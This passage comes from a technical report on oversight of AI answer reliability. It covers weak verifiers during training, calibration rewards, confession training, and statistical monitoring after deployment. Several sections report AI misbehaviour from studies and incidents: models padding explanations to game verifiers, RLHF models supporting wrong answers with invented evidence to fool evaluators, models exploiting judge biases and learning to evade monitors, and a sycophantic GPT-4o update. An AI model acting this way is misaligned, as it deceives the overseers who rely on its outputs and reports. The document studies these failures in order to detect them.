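The panel in that experiment could also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task whose true score a program can calculate. A model had to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the program could work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true score combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of needed features that the explanation cited).

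One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features determine it and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. The verifier gives full marks, but precision is 3/8 and the true score is about 0.55. Within 150 steps, the model learned to pad its explanations this way. The verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

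Another verifier rewarded recall and ignored precision. It had the same effect: the verifier's score ended at 0.974, while the true score was 0.692. A third checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Using a language model as the judge did no harm, and the resulting model's true score kept pace with that of the model trained on the exact reward.

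The damage from the first verifier recurred in all ten replication runs and was statistically clear in seven, but its size varied. The experiments used small models and one narrow task, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for how much damage to expect elsewhere.

### Agreement as a reward

Developers who have no labels can also use agreement among samples as a reward. They treat the most common answer to a question as correct and reward every sample that matches it.

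At first, most of these rewards can be right even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose ten samples are all wrong and the most common answer appears three times. Training wrongly rewards those three samples but rightly gives nothing to the other seven. In one study in the survey, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. This protection disappears as training makes the samples more alike, because all ten rewards are wrong once all ten samples give the same wrong answer.

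Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another run, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A flag based on agreement would have passed more and more of those answers.

Training on agreement can still help on small sets of questions. It raised one model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. In longer training, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when developers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Problems with little agreement are sensible ones to label. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that checking candidate answers improved the labels most on those problems and made almost no difference where agreement was high.

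### When a verifier held up

Some verifiers stayed reliable when used in training. Rule-based checkers for maths answers rarely accept a wrong answer, with a precision of at least 0.99 in one study in the survey. Their usual error is rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. This lowers the trained model's accuracy somewhat, 51.8% against 54.5% in one comparison, but does not give the model wrong answers to imitate.

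A verifier can also accept many wrong answers without much harm if the model doesn't learn to produce more of them. Incomplete tests for a collection of programming tasks raised the training reward by 8.4 points but didn't affect accuracy on other tasks. The number of wrong programs the tests accepted didn't grow over 800 training steps.

A model judge's accuracy is a rough guide to how well it will work in training. In one study, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, while those at or below 81% made it worse. But one verifier resisted deliberate attacks and still failed once a model trained against it, so a developer can't infer from high accuracy before training that a verifier will keep working during training. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

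### Human evaluators after preference training

People can be the weak verifier too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human judgements, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

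Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. On the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programming, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

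This matters for a flag because people also supply its true labels. Suppose 10% of passed answers are wrong and reviewers accept 41% of the wrong ones. Their audit will find errors in 5.9% of passed answers. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept to 65%, the audit will find errors in 3.5%, although 10% are still wrong.

The models are old and small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time, so these percentages don't apply to an expert audit of a current system. More recent work found a similar effect on model judges. When researchers trained a model against judges that reason before giving a verdict, its outputs also fooled a stronger judge kept for evaluation. The outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. In another study, models learned to exploit six of eight biases that researchers had planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 training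 steps.

### Why a squared-error reward favours the truth

A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence accurately, by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). This is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the model states *q*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

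The first term on the right doesn't depend on *q*, and the second is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the average penalty is lowest when the stated probability matches the true one. If the chance of being correct is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. A penalty based on the absolute difference isn't proper, because stating 0.7 would then give an average penalty of 0.42 and exaggerating to 1.0 would reduce it to 0.30.

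A squared penalty by itself creates another bad incentive. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 pays nothing, which is better than paying 0.21 for an honest attempt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add 1 point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = outcome − (*q* − outcome)².

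When the model's stated confidence equals *p*, its actual chance of being correct, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

Damani and colleagues prove that this also works for other proper scoring rules, provided that the penalty is bounded. The logarithmic penalty, −ln of the probability that the model gave to what happened, is unbounded. With this penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer.

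All these formulas treat the verifier's verdict as the truth, so a proper scoring rule rewards accurate confidence in an answer's correctness only if the verdicts are accurate. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the model would score highest by stating a confidence of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.76. If it has learned to write wrong answers that always pass, it would score highest by stating full confidence in them.

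### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs to make the answers to some questions uncertain. They then tested the model on six other question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science. The separate classifier in the table is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are correct.

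| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, in points | Accuracy on new tasks | AUROC on new tasks | ECE on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 |
| Same, plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar questions, leaving it at 3 points. The calibration advantage carried over to new tasks, but the ECE there was still large, at 21 points. Part of the improvement came from the model's written analysis of its own uncertainty. Without that analysis, the ECE on familiar questions was 9 points, but responses were less than half as long.

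In a similar experiment on maths, RLCR reduced the ECE from 26 points to 10 with almost the same accuracy. The separate classifier had the same ECE as RLCR but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR therefore isn't necessarily the better choice for a developer who can run a second model.

Neither method ranks answers well enough for a strict flag. With an AUROC of 0.70, the flag in the running example could pass only about 6% of answers without exceeding its limit.

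### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that training a model for accuracy can conflict with training it for calibration. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, training that favours its correct answers also raises its confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering that confidence. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

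On five collections of maths problems, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 12.8 points after DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 13.9 points after RLCR. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled to 25.8 points, which is good evidence that the separation helps. A model trained for correctness alone had an accuracy of 60.4%, which dropped to 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR's accuracy was less than one point below that second figure.

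DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule for single answers. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which combines whether the answer is correct with the share of correct answers among all samples for that question. Suppose 70% of the samples are correct and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a correct answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 but only 0.15 for stating 0.85, so it does better by overstating its confidence. The measured calibration was still good, so this incentive may matter little in practice, but an overseer shouldn't rely on the formula to guarantee honest confidence.

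### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks the model for two confidence scores. Before reasoning, the model states how likely it is to solve the question, and training compares this score with the share of its sampled answers that are correct. After answering, it states how likely that answer is to be correct, and training compares this score with whether the answer is correct. Both comparisons use squared error.

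They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using the same procedure for every method. Their simplified version of DCPO uses squared error and doesn't give separate rewards to different tokens. The table shows the ECE of the final confidence score in percentage points, first for the smaller model and then for the larger one. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions.

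| Training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 21.1 / 16.2 | 60.9 / 40.0 | 31.7 / 41.8 | 78.9 / 94.2 |
| RLCR | 9.2 / 2.9 | 14.9 / 13.0 | 16.1 / 14.4 | 54.6 / 43.7 |
| DCPO, simplified | 5.9 / 2.7 | 12.7 / 10.0 | 14.1 / 11.9 | 54.0 / 37.4 |
| CALIBER | 2.8 / 2.2 | 9.3 / 2.5 | 8.2 / 11.1 | 29.6 / 39.9 |

All three calibration methods transferred much better than training for correctness alone. CALIBER had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight comparisons, but it lowered maths accuracy by 0.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 points in the larger one. Its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones transferred less evenly, with the smaller model's AUROC at 0.81 on TriviaQA but only 0.59 on GPQA. Even with CALIBER, the smaller model was overconfident on SimpleQA, where its average stated confidence was roughly one in three and about 5% of answers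 were correct.

The maths figures may be slightly too good, because Finlay and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same questions on which they report results. Averages can also hide lower accuracy on some tasks. After RLCR, the larger model scored 42.8% on GPQA, compared with 59.9% after training for correctness alone, although its maths accuracy had hardly changed. Developers should therefore check accuracy on new tasks as well as calibration.

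One method had the model output its confidence only before reasoning. On maths, the larger model had an ECE of 2.3 points but an AUROC of 0.51, apparently because it had learned to output roughly its average accuracy every time. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's reward for the final answer and also uses confidence that the model outputs during its reasoning.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding a different kind of self-report. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early proof of concept for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a prompt asks it for a separate report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, the report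 lists the explicit and implicit instructions and assesses whether the model followed each one.

The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't change the reward for the answer, so a model can report a shortcut without lowering the answer's reward. If reporting it did lower that reward, training would favour leaving shortcuts out of the confession. The method assumes that reporting a fault is easier for the model than inventing a convincing cover story, which may become less true as models improve.

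A confession can't replace a reliability score. It could reveal that the bank's assistant skipped a required check of the current rules. But if the assistant had wrongly learned that customers have 120 days to dispute a payment, its confession wouldn't reveal the error. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* notes that the experiments were fairly small and the confessions weren't always accurate. The method reveals misbehaviour but doesn't correct the reward that caused it.

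### Testing a verifier before training

Some exploitable errors can be found before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations with known faults, such as padding, and measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The rate was 50% for the verifier that checked only the decision and 21% for the one that ignored padding. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. These figures, together with a short trial of how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted what kind of damage each verifier would do.

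By the same measure, the flag in the running example would make the wrong choice in 12.5% of comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer. That is close to the rates for both the verifier that rewarded only recall (13.2%), which did harm, and one with random errors (14.3%), which only weakened the signal. So besides measuring the rate, the developer has to find out whether the wrong answers that pass share a feature that the model could learn to produce.

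### A separate checker that never supplies a reward

The rubric experiment shows the value of keeping a checker out of training, because without the reference panel the researchers would have seen only a rising reward. But such a checker can miss the same errors as the training verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine leading model judges made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes. The creative-writing experiment also shows that training a model to score well with one judge can produce outputs that fool another judge whose scores were never used as a reward. Models can also learn during training to evade monitors, so at least part of the evaluation should use a different kind of evidence, such as running the program or asking an expert.

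As with thresholds, the model version that does best on the separate checker may have done so by luck. If 20 versions all have a true error rate of 2% and each is audited on 750 passed answers, the lowest measured error rate will typically be about 1.1%. The overseer should therefore audit the chosen version again with new labels.

Occasionally adding a trusted checker to the reward is a limited safeguard. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the checker every ten steps restored learning where the faulty verifier had only stalled it. Preventing a collapse required using the checker every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded.

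### Fresh audits at each checkpoint

Old labels don't cover errors the model has learned since, so each audit needs new answers. A full audit of 750 passed answers every 25 steps would require 13,500 labels over 450 steps, or 2,250 hours of review. A smaller audit can at least detect large changes. Suppose the overseer checks 150 passed answers at each checkpoint and investigates if seven or more are wrong. At an error rate of 1.8%, this happens by chance about 2% of the time. In the first table, the error rate is 3.8% after the first round and 6.5% after the second. The audit would catch the first increase only about 35% of the time and the second about 85% of the time. Over 18 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%, so an alarm should lead to a larger audit before anyone abandons the run.

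The overseer can find errors more efficiently by putting the same questions to each version and checking the answers that newly pass, much as Mahmoud and colleagues did with rubric criteria. After the first round in the example, a quarter of these answers would be wrong, so labelling 50 would reveal about 13 errors. The overseer still needs a random sample of all passed answers to estimate the overall error rate.

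### Stopping rules

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training. In all four rubric runs, it was highest at or just before the last checkpoint, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write ten answers per question, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the model when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows while the model is learning to write such answers without the rubric. With the weak verifiers, it stopped narrowing partway through training. In every run, the signal's best point was within 100 steps of the panel's. This result is useful, but it comes from only four runs with one model.

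Calibration can be another reason to stop training early. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that image classifiers and fine-tuned language models both reached their lowest ECE early in training, and that accuracy improved only slightly afterwards. The paper doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but a developer can use early stopping there too, by tracking accuracy, AUROC and ECE on separate labelled questions and keeping the version with the best balance of the three.

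Stopping training limits the damage but doesn't undo it. In the medical run with the weak verifier, 39% of the newly credited criteria were already credited wrongly at the first measurement, long before the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. So even the best checkpoint has learned some of the verifier's mistakes, and its flag needs a new audit before anyone relies on it.

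## Detecting in deployment that the flag has gone wrong

An audit at release covers only the system as released. Recent company reports show that the usual quality checks can miss later changes for weeks. These reports describe drops in answer quality and don't mention reliability flags, but a flag on the same systems would have been exposed to the same faults.

### Faults that the usual checks missed

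Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in serving its Claude models that made some answers worse in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August in how traffic was spread over the servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
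- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit the context. Some English answers had Thai or Chinese characters in them.
- In late August, new code for selecting tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause.

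Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but the company couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation until they became more frequent late in the month. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

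In the fault with the foreign characters, the misplaced tokens had high probabilities, so a flag based on token probabilities might have given a corrupted answer a high score.

In the GPT-4o case, users' approval hid the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the trial. None of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. After two days of watching usage and feedback, the company decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and on 28 April it began restoring the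 previous version.

User ratings had influenced both the training and the trial, so the trial was a poor independent check. An overseer who treated thumbs-up ratings as true labels would have the same problem, and might have seen the flag's measured error rate fall after this update.

A comparable case in 2026 involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant in March and April to a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The bug, which occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. After user feedback prompted an investigation,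 Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Small drops in accuracy are easy to miss. If a system is 80% accurate, two tests on separate sets of 500 questions will differ by at least three points about a quarter of the time by chance. The overseer therefore needs a check that accumulates evidence from real outputs.

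### Why repeated significance tests give false alarms

Checking a random sample of passed answers every week, and raising an alarm when the error rate is significantly above 2%, will probably cause at least one false alarm a year. With 100 answers a week, the alarm is raised at five or more errors. If the true error rate is exactly 2%, this happens in about 5% of weeks, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. At the flag's usual error rate of 1.8%, that chance is still 84%.

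Pooling all the audits so far and retesting the total after each one doesn't solve the problem. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test whose timing is fixed in advance, but an overseer who keeps testing will stop the first time the results look bad. Even if the true rate is exactly 2%, the running total will eventually look significantly too high if the overseer keeps testing.

The overseer could make each weekly test stricter by raising an alarm only at eight or more errors in 100. This would keep the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. But if the error rate rose to 6%, a weekly audit would find that many errors only a quarter of the time, so detection would take four weeks on average. The test also doesn't use evidence from earlier weeks.

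### A test that allows a look after every audit

A betting test keeps the evidence and allows the overseer to look as often as they like. The overseer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that at most 2% of passed answers are wrong. After each audited answer, the stake changes by the rule

new stake = old stake × [1 + *λ* × (outcome − 0.02)],

where the outcome is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The bet *λ* may depend on earlier results, but the overseer must fix it before seeing the next one. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20.

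For a bet tuned to an error rate of 6%, *λ* is 2.04. Each error triples the stake, and each correct answer reduces it by about 4%. Three errors in the first ten audits would raise the stake to 3³ × 0.959⁷, or about 20, and set off the alarm. Six errors in the first 92 would also set it off.

At an error rate of 2%, the bet is fair, because the average factor is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 ≈ 1. At lower rates the overseer loses on average, so a false alarm is unlikely however often the overseer looks. If the stake had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, an overseer who stopped there would end up with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average. That is more than the starting stake, which is impossible when the bet is fair or worse. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, called Ville's inequality, that an alarm at 1/*α* has a false-alarm probability of at most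 *α*.

The level of 20 is valid here because the overseer knows the limit and can calculate fair odds from it. Sadhuka and colleagues monitor an AI agent during a single task, using a score given after each step, and try to stop runs that will fail. Their problem is harder because they have to estimate from labelled runs how much more likely each series of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. Since these estimated odds may be wrong, they set the alarm level from the highest values the odds reached in successful runs. They need at least 59 successful runs to have 95% confidence that at most 5% of such runs will set off the alarm. Their method can save the resources needed to complete a failing run, but it doesn't test whether the system as a whole has become less reliable.

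### How long detection takes

The delay depends mainly on how far the error rate has risen. If the bet is tuned to an error rate of 6% and 6% of answers are wrong, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by 0.06 × ln 3 + 0.94 × ln 0.959 = 0.027 per audit. It must grow by ln 20, or 3.0, to raise an alarm, which takes roughly 110 audits. The delay varies greatly by chance, with the probability of an alarm just over half within 100 audits and about 80% within 200.

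For a smaller rise, the overseer needs a smaller bet. With a bet tuned to 3%, each error raises the stake by half and each correct answer costs 1%. The same calculation gives these approximate delays for both bets:

| True error among passed answers | Bet tuned to 6% | Bet tuned to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 audits | 95 audits |
| 6% | 110 audits | 205 audits |
| 4% | 760 audits | 470 audits |
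| 3% | Possibly never | 1,350 audits |

At 100 audits a week, a rise to 6% takes about one week to detect and a rise to 3% about three months. The larger bet is unsuitable for error rates below about 3.7%, because the stake then shrinks on average. An overseer who doesn't know how large a rise to expect can put half of the stake on each bet and add the results. Detection then takes about 140 audits for a rise to 6% and about 1,670 for a rise to 3%, roughly a quarter more in each case than with the bet suited to that rise.

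A small rise in the error rate can let through more wrong answers than a large one because it takes longer to detect. In the running example, a rise to 3% would let about 120 more wrong answers a week than usual past the flag, or 1,600 before the alarm goes off. A rise to 6% would let through over 400 more a week, but fewer than 500 before the alarm.

Anthropic's routing error would have been very hard to detect this way at first. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong and had passed the flag, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have raised the error rate only from 1.8% to 2.6%. Detecting that increase takes more than 3,500 audits. If the misrouted share had stayed at 16%, the error rate would have been about 17.5%, and about 19 audits would have been enough.

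### What happens after a long quiet period

After months of losing bets, the stake has to recover before the test can raise an alarm. With the bet tuned to an error rate of 6%, half a year at the usual 1.8% would shrink the stake almost to nothing. If errors then rose to 6%, detection would take about 2,170 audits (five months) instead of 110.

The overseer can avoid this by dividing the stake of 1 into 52 equal parts and starting to bet with a new part each week. The alarm still sounds when the total reaches 20, so the chance of a false alarm in the year remains at most 5%. The part that starts when the errors rise has to grow by a factor of 1,040, which takes about 260 audits. That is more than the ideal 110 but fewer than the strict weekly test needs.

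Another solution is to adjust the bet to recent results and bet little or nothing while errors are rare. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) sets each bet from past outcomes to make the stake grow about as fast as possible. This method avoids large losses in good periods, but if it gives old results too much weight, it will be slow to increase the bet when something goes wrong.

### Changes in errors and changes in scores

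Some monitors look for any change in the scores. Conformal test martingales, for example, use a similar betting process to test whether the scores are still exchangeable. They don't need true labels, so they can use all 12,000 answers a week and detect a large change within hours. But as Dubey and Huo point out, they can sound an alarm when the scores have changed but the errors haven't.

The two kinds of test react differently to changes at the bank:

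| Change | Test of the error rate | Test of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| An update raises every score, and the overseer raises the threshold to match | No alarm | Alarm |
| Complaints rise from 10% to 40% of messages | Alarm | Alarm |
| The bank shortens the time limit for disputes, and the assistant keeps giving the old one | Alarm if enough answers are affected | No alarm |

With a score test, the overseer would therefore look for a problem after a harmless update and miss the outdated time limit. The error test's weakness is that it relies on the audit's labels. If reviewers start to accept convincing wrong answers, the stake stays low.

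Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests treating a deployed model as an industrial process that may change at an unknown time. The article, which contains no experiments, lists several quantities to monitor, including calibration, user corrections, agreement with retrieved documents and the error rate in particular groups. Some of these are direct evidence that the flag is failing and others are only reasons to investigate, so an overseer should decide in advance which ones justify withdrawing it.

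### Monitoring across model versions

Dubey and Huo designed their monitor for systems that change repeatedly. The system they consider answers multiple-choice questions using retrieved documents and returns a set of possible answers. A miss is a set that leaves out the correct answer. For each new version, the operator uses labelled questions to set a threshold and to calculate an allowance, an upper bound on the version's miss rate. The monitor then bets the stake on the miss rate exceeding this allowance.

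The operator has to follow these rules:

1. Choose the new version before drawing the labelled questions that will set its threshold.
2. Count every attempt to certify a version, including discarded ones, against a single budget for errors.
3. Fix the threshold, the allowance and the bet before each question arrives.

The same stake then carries over through every update. The chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most the alarm's budget plus the budget for wrong certificates, however many updates there are. If the updates did not share a budget for wrong certificates, the risk of a wrong certificate would grow with every update, as it does when an overseer tests many thresholds.

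Dubey and Huo tested the monitor by replaying answers from Qwen2.5 models to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. With a total budget of 5%, it raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. When they replaced the model with a weaker one and set the threshold with fresh labels for the new model, it missed 8.9% of answers, below the target of 10%. With a threshold based on the old model's scores, it missed 15.4%.

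These results come from simulations in which the monitor receives a true label for every question. An overseer doing 100 audits a week would need almost a year to collect 5,000 labels. The allowance can also be much looser than the target. With 100 labelled questions, the allowance in the model swap was 17.5%, so a monitor using it should not sound an alarm at a miss rate of 15.4%.

The overseer in the running example can use a simpler version. The limit is 2% for every model, so the monitor always tests the same claim and doesn't need a new allowance after each update. It can carry the same stake through any number of updates without extra risk of a false alarm. The overseer still needs fresh labels to choose a good threshold for each model, but the alarm doesn't depend on that choice.

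### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have also tried to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labelling that data. Two well-known methods from work on older classifiers, mainly for images, use labelled answers from before the shift and only the model's scores from after it.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed the difference of confidences in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. The simplest version assumes that accuracy falls by as much as the average score:

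estimated accuracy = old accuracy − (old average score − new average score).

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It works as follows:

1. Find the score below which the share of old answers equals the old error rate. If 10% of the old answers were wrong, this is the score that 10% of them fall below.
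2. Count the share of new answers below the same score. This share is the estimated new error rate.

Both methods did well when they were introduced. Guillory and colleagues reported that the difference of confidences cut the error in predicted accuracy by almost half on several realistic shifts. Garg and colleagues found that average thresholded confidence was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across a range of datasets.

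The audit of 800 answers used earlier to set the threshold shows how they can go wrong. Accuracy in that audit was 90% and the average score was 0.849. Now let accuracy fall to 60%, while correct answers keep the same distribution of scores as before and so do wrong ones. The mix of scores changes like this:

| Score | Share of answers before | Share of answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50.0% | 34.6% |
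| 0.85 | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.60 | 17.5% | 40.0% |

The average score falls 7 points to 0.778, so the difference of confidences gives an estimated accuracy of 83%. For average thresholded confidence, the lowest-scoring 10% of old answers make up 57% of the old bottom row. With ties broken at random, the same share of the new bottom row is 23% of all new answers, so the estimated accuracy is 77%. Both methods detect the decline but greatly underestimate it.

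The difference of confidences underestimates the drop in accuracy because correct answers scored only 0.235 higher on average than wrong ones. If 30% of all answers change from correct to wrong, the average score therefore falls by only 30 × 0.235 ≈ 7 points. An overseer who knew that the shift was of this kind could divide the 7 points by 0.235 to recover the 30. This is the same correction as for a fallible judge, and it fails in the same way if wrong answers start to receive different scores.

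### Why no label-free method always works

The same scores could have come from a much milder change. The week may have brought more hard questions, with answers at each score still correct as often as before. In that case, accuracy would be 79% given the new mix of scores, and average thresholded confidence would be nearly right. The error rate among the passed answers would be 1.9%, which is within the limit, compared with 10% in the first case. The overseer sees the same scores in both cases, so no calculation from the scores can give the right answer for both.

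Reading the questions and answers as well doesn't solve the problem. On the day the bank shortens its time limit, customers may ask the same questions and get the same answers as the day before, even though the correct answer has changed. That change can't be detected from the unlabelled data.

Garg and colleagues prove that old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs determine a model's new accuracy only if they also determine how the correct answers depend on the new inputs. If a method could estimate the accuracy of any classifier without labels, someone could take two classifiers that differ only in their answers to one group of questions, compare the estimates, and learn which answers were better. Repeating this for every group would give them the correct answers without checking any. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier, and any method that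 seems to avoid this difficulty must rely on an assumption about the shift.

Such a method can still be useful if its assumption is roughly right. But on the cloudy satellite images, confidence mostly didn't fall when accuracy did, so both methods would have missed much of the decline. An overseer can use these estimates to decide where to look, but a reassuring estimate shouldn't replace an audit.

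### An alarm plan that uses cheap signals to direct audits

A practical plan combines a small random audit, which can establish that the flag is failing, with cheap signals that can show where:

1. Each week, have experts check 100 passed answers drawn at random, and update the main stake after each one.
2. Each day, track the pass rate, the average score, a label-free accuracy estimate and the number of complaints. Break them down by topic, model version, server type and user setting.
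3. Keep asking the live system a fixed set of questions with known answers.
4. When a signal changes, draw a fresh random sample of passed answers from the affected group and test it with a separate stake.
5. If a stake reaches its alarm level, stop relying on the flag for the answers it covers until someone has found the cause.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These evaluations could reveal a routing error that does not exist on a test server. The fixed questions need to be replaced regularly as the bank's rules change.

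Breaking the signals down by group can matter more than making them sophisticated. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind OpenAI's coding assistant Codex investigated complaints that neither its own use nor its main product metrics had explained. The team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware, and ran evaluations on each hardware type. They found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and removed it. They also found a bug, affecting less than 0.25% of sessions, that made the model switch languages mid-answer. They did not find a single large cause, so a rise in complaints doesn't always have one fixable cause.

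In another case, counting words was enough to reveal a problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had started to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. When researchers later split the traffic by user setting, they found that a personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. This led them to a reward that favoured such words. The habit was mostly harmless, but an overseer could use the same kind of count to identify a setting or topic that deserves an audit.

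A directed audit can save a lot of time when a fault is concentrated in one part of the traffic. If one type of server handles 5% of the traffic and 40% of its passed answers are now wrong, the overall error rate among passed answers rises to only 3.7%. Detecting that rise would take about 500 random audits, even with a bet tuned to that rate. If complaints point to that server type, the overseer can sample its answers alone. If the overseer allows for ten such investigations a year with a total false-alarm risk of 5%, each needs an alarm level of 200. With the bet tuned to 6%, about 13 audits would be enough.

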